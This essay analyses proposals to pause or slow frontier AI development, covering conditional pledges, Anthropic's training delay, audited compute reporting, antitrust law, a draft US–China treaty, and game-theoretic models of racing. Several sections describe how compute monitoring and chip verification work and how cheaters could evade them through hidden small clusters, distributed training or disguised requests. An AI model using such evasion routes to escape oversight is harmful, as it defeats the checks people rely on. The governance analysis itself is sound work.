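A company deciding on its own whether to stop takes its rivals' behaviour as given, as a researcher does when deciding whether to resign. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay explained why stopping alone can look like a mistake. Suppose a company's managers think AI has an 80% chance of going well if they build it quickly, but only a 60% chance if another company does. By their estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

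Suppose they also think the chance would be 90% if everyone stopped for a while. Their best policy is then to stop on condition that the others do.

| The company's position | Rivals would stop if it did | Rivals would carry on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| "We will carry on" | 80% | 80% |
| "We will stop" | 90% | 60% |
| "We will stop if the others do" | 90% | 80% |

The conditional promise is at least as good as the alternatives in both columns. It also works if every company considers itself the most careful, a belief that *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes as part of the problem. Companies that each believe the 80% and the 60% could accept a joint pause without settling which of them is the most careful. Separate refusals fail among the same companies because each expects the 60%.

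Anthropic has tried both approaches, first with the pledge it dropped in February 2026 and then with its conditional offer in June.

Two companies that each promise to pause if the other does can still end up waiting for the other to move first. They need something to start the pause, such as a date, a test result or an announcement by an auditor. Some companies might also prefer to continue even if they knew everyone else had stopped, which would make the situation a true prisoner's dilemma. Conditional promises can restrain these companies too, because cheating would lead the others to resume, but only if the others found out.

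Researchers could use the same device. Suppose staff at the invented company sign a pledge to resign that takes effect only once 200 have signed. If those 200 leave, the company can fill 50 of the posts, so it loses 15% of its research labour. The threshold means that nobody risks their job for a protest too small to matter. The pledge would also have to keep them from joining rivals. Even then, it would delay the industry by no more than the company's lead.

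### Agreeing on a limit and checking it

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a threshold for such a promise on 22 November. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before (lower is better), and on other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects major new capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.7, according to a passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

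Companies would have to agree on how to measure perplexity. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers their perplexity per token, so comparing models by that measure would make Anthropic's look closer to the limit than they are.

Perplexity also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same score from pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of capabilities and o3 scored 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A company that had reached the limit could therefore put more effort into reinforcement learning, or spend the time looking for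 better ways to train.

The companies must also decide how many of them have to join. If the pause needs everyone, any company can block it. If it needs only A and B from the example, it can start sooner, but it gains just three months before C overtakes them.

Checks need to be quick because the leading companies are close together. If C secretly kept working for three months while A and B stopped, it would catch up with A. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, classify it as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In their invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% to serve customers and 4% for research that doesn't advance capabilities.

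In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that compute needs monitoring even if a company has only promised not to use its newest model for research, because the company could break almost any such rule on unmonitored chips. Some trust would still be necessary, since Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capabilities work precisely.

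### What Anthropic's delay achieved

Without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the decision, and Lotz reports that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the US companies are, and it is almost half of a three-month lead.

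A commenter asked StanislavKrym whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be planning to work on their later training anyway. Another commenter replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a trick. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic has not published audited figures for its compute use.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research into better models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency extend it.

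annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a mandatory wait might work. The company would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, which would start the clock. Until the time was up, staff could use that version only for safety testing, but they could continue to train it. A ban on further training would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing, and better training methods would pile up in the meantime.

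Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much these measures would slow AI down. In their model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though they think this estimate is slightly too low. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

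| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
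| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |

Takeoff is the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The two sets of results come from versions of the same model, so they are not independent.

The assumptions about waiting periods are generous. Lifland assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in the models, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day estimate depends on developers continuing to wait throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment at one company. Rivals that didn't wait could offset the delay.

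Delaying the pretraining run has such a small effect because research continues. Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better training methods with the help of existing models, and use what they find in the January run. They lose only the extra help the new model would have given them during those six weeks. If that help would have made their research 5% to 7% faster, they lose two to three days. In the earlier illustration, losing one researcher who contributes as much as a hundred others caused a similar delay.

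Waiting periods do more because they apply to each new model, but ten 60-day waits wouldn't add up to a 600-day delay. Researchers would use the previous model in the meantime, and Gould and Bostock point out that it would be only slightly behind. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

Restricting compute for research could have a larger effect. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, but they think this would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows research at once and the wait helps more in the long run.

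### Competition law

Anthropic could make both of its November decisions alone, but agreeing with OpenAI and Google to make them together might have broken US antitrust law. Felstead explained the problem in June 2026. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits for competition against the harm, but they treat a few types as illegal in themselves, whatever the reason. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors not to develop or release products.

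Even if a court weighed the benefits of a pause, it might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an AI pause, because the harm could be catastrophic and fall mainly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

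The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a safety test stops related work and notifies the others, who stop similar work until certain safety thresholds are reached. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself, more if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, and the most if the companies sign a formal agreement. The commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause effective also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

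*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny could also discourage milder cooperation, such as joint safety testing. Ten months later, on 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

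According to Felstead, the subscribers would need to show an agreement, because companies that reach the same decision separately don't violate Section 1. Saying "I will stop if the others do" is legally riskier than saying "I will stop", because it can look like an offer to competitors.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Altman said safety work does not need to wait for one, the Associated Press reported. That is true of work a company can do alone and of some exchanges of information. For example, Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures without a waiver. But a binding promise to stop training is much closer to the agreements that Section 1 forbids.

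The main argument against a waiver is that companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. A few companies already dominate frontier AI. If they could agree to delay new models, they might save billions on training, face less pressure to cut prices, and describe the arrangement as a safety measure. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and prefers a narrow mechanism with conditions to prevent abuse.

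Guidance could specify when a court should weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it automatically. It would not protect companies from every lawsuit, because state attorneys general do not have to follow the federal authorities' enforcement choices. A law requiring developers to stop at a stated level of capability would largely remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Felstead considered this the cleanest solution but did not expect such a law soon.

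### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

Two or three days may understate the effect of Anthropic's delay if it encourages others to act. There is some evidence that companies respond to each other. Pachocki cited Amodei's call for shared safety measures when publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures, even though the figures gave competitors a clearer idea of OpenAI's progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) urged Anthropic to publish its own. On 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI's post, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and wrote that he was "responding in kind".

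Anthropic also promised in September to let in outside evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later called for similar steps across the industry. Anthropic's example may have helped, but the order of events doesn't prove that it did. Both cases involve openness, which harms a company much less than falling behind would.

Amodei admits that Anthropic's lead also speeds up the race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) questions Amodei's evidence from recruitment. Candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may praise one of its practices, and the companies they reject may then overestimate how much it matters to applicants.

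A more modest reason for taking small steps is that they give companies practice. Lifland welcomes Anthropic's 14-day wait partly because it gives the company experience with the method. Staff may find loopholes while the wait is short and little depends on it. Larsen and Dean similarly favor audited compute reports because governments could write rules faster if companies had already tested the system. These benefits are plausible, but they depend on governments or other companies using what Anthropic learns.

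A company that voluntarily delays a model may also convince politicians that its warnings are sincere. Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as evidence that the company believed in the laws he was proposing. But since he opposes a pause, a politician who followed his advice would support limits on the speed of AI development rather than a halt.

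## What an international pause would have to contain

A government that wanted a halt rather than a slowdown would need terms that other governments could sign and verify. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want development to stop until people can build superintelligence safely, which may take decades. They concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign the treaty and that its numerical limits are guesses that need more study.

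### Who joins and who decides

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. The council could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body would organise inspections and could change the limits alone in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Other countries would have little say, but they would have a good reason to join because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to nonmembers. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status could prevent it from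 signing. It already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

### Limits on training and chips

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the working rules limit the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The agreement treats any unauthorised run that breaks these limits as an attempt to build superintelligence:

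- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).
- Nobody may give an existing model more than 10^23 operations of further training.
- For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

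These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors could enter. Countries would have 120 days to arrange this. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move small clusters into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a hobbyist could not easily break the ban.

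### Limits on research

A limit on compute becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a run at the 10^24 limit in November 2026 would achieve what took 3 × 10^24 when they published the draft. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of up to a 60-fold fall each year, which would make the same run equivalent to one of 6 × 10^25 at publication. Barnett co-wrote the draft and is not the Matthew Barnett who argued against a long pause. At either rate, the draft has lost some of its safety margin, and a government signing it now should probably ask for a lower limit.

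The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and allow the rest under supervision. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Peter Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

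### Enforcement and ending

A member that suspects another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and once the council approved it, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, and the draft does not take away a suspect's vote, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though nobody has ever requested one. A veto would look suspicious, and the two countries would still have their own intelligence services, but a government could reasonably insist on a better rule before signing.

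Members would first respond to a violation with measures like trade sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could hack an AI project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a country that had never signed. The other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues put this in writing because they think a clear threat deters violations better than a vague one.

The agreement has no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still face attack if it then pursued superintelligence. The paper suggests conditions for lifting the pause, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and strong controls on misuse, but these are not in the articles themselves. Ending the pause would require an amendment, which the United States or China could veto.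 Matthew Barnett's worry about pauses that never end therefore applies to this draft. A government that shared his worry could ask for an expiry date that members would have to vote to extend.

### Finding chips and checking what they do

Inspectors would have to locate the chips, secure the buildings that house them, check what the chips are running, and look for undeclared projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could do this when they don't trust each other.

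*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Very few companies can make advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Chips that customers already own are harder to trace. Owners would have to declare them, and officials would compare the declarations with sales records. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and the paper suggests that more work could trace all but about a million. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in. Epoch had found the buildings for only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large buildings.

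Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave. In future, chips might report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the time each answer took would show roughly how far the chip was from that server. This would fail if somebody extracted the chip's secret key, because another device could then answer in its place.

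Checking what the chips are doing is harder. An operator could keep a log of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to see whether the results match. The operator won't want a rival government to see its code, so the reruns would have to be done on a computer that both sides trust not to leak it.

A simpler option is to slow the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chip that answers users' questions mostly sends out text. Inspectors could, for example, leave fast connections within a group of 128 chips and slow the connections to everything else. This would work better for an agreement with a high limit than for the 2025 draft, because 128 H100s could reach 10^24 operations by themselves in about three months.

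A third possibility is to attach a guard processor to each chip. The processor would record what is in the chip's memory and block forbidden connections. It would sit inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with the case.

| Task | Possible now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Declarations, sales records, monitoring of factories | Chips that securely report their location |
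| Securing data centres | Inspectors, cameras, counting | Chips secure enough to monitor from a distance |
| Checking what runs | Inspectors with access to the code, or switching the chips off | Slower cables (minor changes), guard processors (up to two years to design and test one type), computers that both sides trust |
| Finding secret projects | Informants, interviews, satellites, electricity records | Reliable ways to find small clusters |

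Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they studied need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for them. A pause that began soon would therefore need many more inspectors than one that began in five years, and governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres.

### Secret projects

Informants are probably the best defence against a secret project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement would also offer asylum to informants and their families.

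Without an informant, governments would have to detect the data centre from outside. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how fast a cluster could reach the banned level, and what Koopmanschap and Barten say about detecting one.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Satellites can usually spot the cooling equipment |
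| 1,000 | 12 days | The cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's |
| 100 | 4 months | Fits in a 12-metre container |

A cluster of 1,000 H100s is hard to spot and could be used to break the ban in less than two weeks. The visibility column covers only clusters that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public research suggests.

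A higher limit would be easier to enforce. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training only above 10^27 operations, which would take 10,000 H100s more than three years. Anyone trying to break that limit quickly would need a cluster that is hard to hide. But a limit that high would leave a smaller margin of safety, because companies could legally train models with 1,000 times as much compute as the 2025 draft allows.

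Cheaters could also link several small clusters over the internet and train one model across them. Peter Barnett suggests that internet providers could watch for suspicious traffic, but warns that skilled opponents might get around this.

### Better algorithms and AI researchers

Better algorithms are among the hardest things to control, because people can invent many of them with very little equipment. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the methods. The draft agreement lets anybody keep 16 without monitoring, which is enough for a researcher to do banned work.

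Using the results of forbidden research would be riskier than doing it. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheat would eventually want a bigger cluster, and most bigger clusters would have inspectors. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs there for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. These reviews would not catch a project with its own large secret cluster.

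Governments could also keep track of the researchers. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, few enough for officials to interview regularly. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

A pause would be much harder to enforce once AI can do AI research. A secret project would no longer need to recruit well-known scientists, who might be missed or might talk. It would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Peter Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few, so inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. Deleting the model would not be enough, because a country could not prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy. The weights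 of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett concludes that governments should act before anyone trains a model that can do AI research.

Governments may already be too late to follow that advice in full. The 2025 draft lets people run existing models because those of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that newer models already speed up AI research. Governments that signed the draft today would need to stop companies from using their current models for that research. They could require companies to use software that scans requests for signs of AI research, as companies already do for biological weapons, or allow chips to run only approved models. Scher warns that users can disguise their requests, and neither method works on chips that nobody is monitoring.

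### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic's essay of June 2026 set out conditions for a credible pause but did not provide the text of an agreement. The draft meets some of these conditions better than others.

| Anthropic's condition | The 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Well-resourced labs in several countries stop | Applies to every developer in every member country, with pressure on the rest |
| They stop under the same conditions | The same limits for all, but possibly lighter inspections at sensitive sites such as military data centres |
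| Each can verify that the others have stopped | Strong for large declared sites, weak for small hidden ones |
| The parties agree what triggers the pause | The pause starts when the agreement enters into force |
| They agree what lifts it | Only suggestions, and the council must be unanimous |
| They agree who adjudicates | The Executive Council, where the accused may have a vote |

Anthropic was pessimistic about verification, saying that even detecting violations, a lower standard than verifying full compliance, is much harder for AI than for other technologies. The inputs to AI have many ordinary uses, and a developer that secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

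Anthropic pointed to the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles as evidence that countries can verify such agreements, but added that such verification systems took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". Inspectors can reveal violations but can't make a country stay in an agreement, and the United States withdrew from this one in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

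Anthropic's conditions are about labs, whereas the draft binds states. This matters for verification because a company can let inspectors into its own data centres but not into a military one.

### Partial pauses

A pause that leaves out some countries or some kinds of work could be worse than none, a danger Karnofsky (2023) described early on in *We're Not Ready*. He would choose a worldwide pause covering general improvements to AI, the training methods behind them and the production of more hardware for large training runs. The pause would end when people knew how to go a little further with negligible risk, and resume before the risk grew. He feared that campaigning for such a pause would produce something much weaker.

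If only some countries paused, researchers could move to the others. A ban on large training runs that left out chips and methods would create an overhang, so AI's abilities would jump suddenly once the ban ended or somebody got around it. Rules with many loopholes would work like an honour system, letting the least worried developers get ahead while the most worried stopped.

Karnofsky thought a US law against training runs larger than those behind the best existing models would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could limit the risks. He thought so even if enforcement was weak at first and the law did nothing about hardware, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. But he expected a pause by executive order to be harmful if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel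 it. He had little confidence in either judgement, but they suggest that a partial pause needs to last long enough for governments to fill its gaps.

The 2025 draft fills most of the gaps on paper. It puts pressure on countries that stay out, limits further training of existing models and restricts research into better methods. Hardware is the main exception. The draft stops people from designing better chips but lets factories keep making current ones unless the council sets a cap. Without one, members could stockpile large numbers of chips during the pause.

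Other proposals leave out more. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, of which four limit training and four deal only with verification. Of the proposals that limit training, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre include no measures for finding hidden data centres. Only the 2025 draft and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues provide for caps on chip production.

Even the 2025 draft relies on honesty where inspectors cannot check compliance, especially for research on small clusters. It could also lose provisions during negotiations. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to the full agreement, starting with joint declarations and advance notice of large training runs. If negotiators agreed to ban large runs but could not agree on how to monitor research, they would produce one of the partial pauses that Karnofsky feared.

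### What a government adviser has to know

An adviser on an international pause would need to know the following, none of which a researcher needs in order to choose a job:

- How many AI chips each country has, including illegal ones. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.
- How small a data centre the government's own intelligence services can find.
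- How much compute it takes to train a dangerous model this year, and how quickly that amount is falling.
- Which existing models can do AI research well enough that somebody must monitor their use.
- Which military sites the government would open to foreign inspectors, and what it would ask to see in return.
- What the law allows. The US government can take private chips for public purposes if it pays for them, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether it can automatically classify dangerous research that private citizens produce.
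- How long a country would need to build a dangerous system after breaking the agreement, and whether the others could stop it in that time.
- What evidence would justify ending the pause, and which governments could veto that decision.
- Whether rival governments would sign the agreement and keep to it.

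## Models of how rival states would respond to a pause

Whether a rival government would sign an agreement to pause, and then keep to it, depends on what it could gain by racing and on what it expects others to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of how people's decisions affect one another's results, has two standard models of such a rivalry. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer a joint pause. In an assurance game, each side would rather pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so whether they pause depends largely on whether they trust each other. People who disagree about whether China would join a pause often disagree about which model fits.

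### One case that can be either game

Suppose that two states each choose whether to pause or race. A state that wins the race safely gets 10 and the loser gets nothing. A joint pause is worth 4 to each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Any race, whether one state takes part or both, has a probability p of ending in a catastrophe that costs each state 20. One state's average results are then:

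| | The other state pauses | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 4 | −20p |
| It races | 10 − 30p | 5 − 25p |

At p = 0.1, a state can expect 7 from racing alone and 4 from a joint pause. If the other state is racing, racing too brings 2.5 and pausing brings −2. Racing is better in both cases, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma: both race and get 2.5 each, although a joint pause would give them 4 each.

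Above p = 0.2, racing alone is worth less than a joint pause, and the states are in an assurance game. At p = 0.3, racing against a paused state is worth 1, compared with 4 for a joint pause. But if the other state races, pausing is worth −6 and racing is worth −2.5, because a paused state runs the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of winning. If q is the probability that the other state pauses, the expected value is 10q − 6 for pausing and 3.5q − 2.5 for racing. Pausing is therefore better when q is above 3.5/6.5, or about 54%.

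| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | How sure a state must be that the other will pause |
|---|---|
| 10% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 25% | 71% |
| 30% | 54% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 22% |

The two governments may disagree about the danger. If the United States puts it at 30% and China puts it at 10%, China will race whatever the United States does, and the United States, knowing this, should race too. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) therefore wants campaigners to make both China and American sceptics "properly scared".

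China's response would also depend on the terms of the pause. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. If such a deal were worth 1 to China instead of 4, China would have to estimate the risk at more than 30%, rather than 20%, to prefer the deal to racing alone.

In this highly simplified case, the two states start level, choose once and at the same time, and cannot inspect each other. A pause is all or nothing, carries no risk and never ends, and no third state can overtake them both. The numbers are invented, and a government that cared more about winning or less about catastrophe would have different thresholds.

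One especially important simplification is that the risk is the same with one racer as with two. Competition might make both states careless and so raise the risk. If the risk is 30% with one racer and above 44% with two, a state should pause whatever the other does, because joining the race would add more danger than the chance of winning is worth.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, made a similar point with three games. Building is always the better choice in an ordinary arms race, and never in a "suicide race", where building the AI destroys everyone. If building carries a 50% chance of doom, each player in Grace's example does best by copying the other. Grace complained that people assume they are in an ordinary arms race without checking how dangerous they think AI is.

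### How much a state would have to fear AI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue against treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. They start with typical payoffs (4 for racing alone, 3 for a joint pause, 2 for a joint race and 0 for pausing alone) and then revise two of them.

They cut the value of a joint race from 2 to 1, because they think supporters of racing underestimate its dangers. Even if developers learn to control AI, a race could provoke a preventive war or undermine nuclear deterrence, for example by making it easier to find an enemy's submarines. A race also leaves too little time for laws and diplomacy. Much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a government that won't stop when a model fails the test.

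The value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else). A country one generation of models behind might still be able to defend itself. It could also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised table, a state whose rival pauses gets 3 whether it races or pauses, and a state whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing is never worse than pausing and sometimes better, so a government with any doubt that its rival will pause would still race.

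Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's stronger argument is that a government can affect what its rival does. A country that races convinces others that they must race too, whereas offers of cooperation, inspections and sanctions could persuade them not to. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless, because they think no state is in that situation. They are less sure about deterrence, such as threatening to sabotage any country that gets close to superintelligence. Deterrence could gain time, but better chips and methods would eventually make large, easily targeted data centres unnecessary, and an attack on a data centre could start a war.

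*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control must be before a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. It assumes that racing improves a state's chance of winning, but that a racing state which wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a paused state has none. The harm from a catastrophe is measured relative to the value of winning safely, so a harm of 2 means that catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good.

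For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | Cost at which a state pauses if its rival does | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technical uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage 30% smaller, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, in the region Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, both states race. Between the two thresholds, in Trust, they play an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause. Above the second, in Safe Harmony, both pause without needing any promise from the other. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence encourages pausing because it makes a sprint less likely to win.

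The fourth possibility, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. If the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty, the leader would pause even if its rival kept racing once the cost of catastrophe exceeded about 1.4, but the follower would join the pause only above 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it. A large American lead could therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

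In this model, however, one of the two states still wins when both pause. The "moratorium" is closer to very careful development than to a halt, so a real ban would probably be less attractive to the leader.

Roussel and colleagues also claim that a stable moratorium is becoming more likely because people are more afraid of losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly open letters, American polls, and government summits and institutes from 2023 and 2024. It shows that concern has spread, but little of it bears on how the Chinese leadership weighs the risk. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

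### Gan's agreement clock

These games don't model the passage of time, so they can't show whether a pause that works in its first month will still work in its third year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) takes time into account.

Gan's model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. Diffusion is fastest when the gap is wide, because there is more to copy. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it and must rely on its own slower research. It therefore needs more than six months to catch up. If both countries' underlying speeds are constant, the time is

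ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With u = 3.9 and δ = 0.132, the follower takes 12 months, twice its original lag. In Gan's fuller version, where better AI also speeds up research, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion and the catch-up time is again 12 months. That is the longest the leader could pause alone without losing its lead.

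If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same but the danger of cheating grows. Gan assumes that both keep installing chips and that compute doubles every six months. A follower that secretly breaks the agreement on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond.

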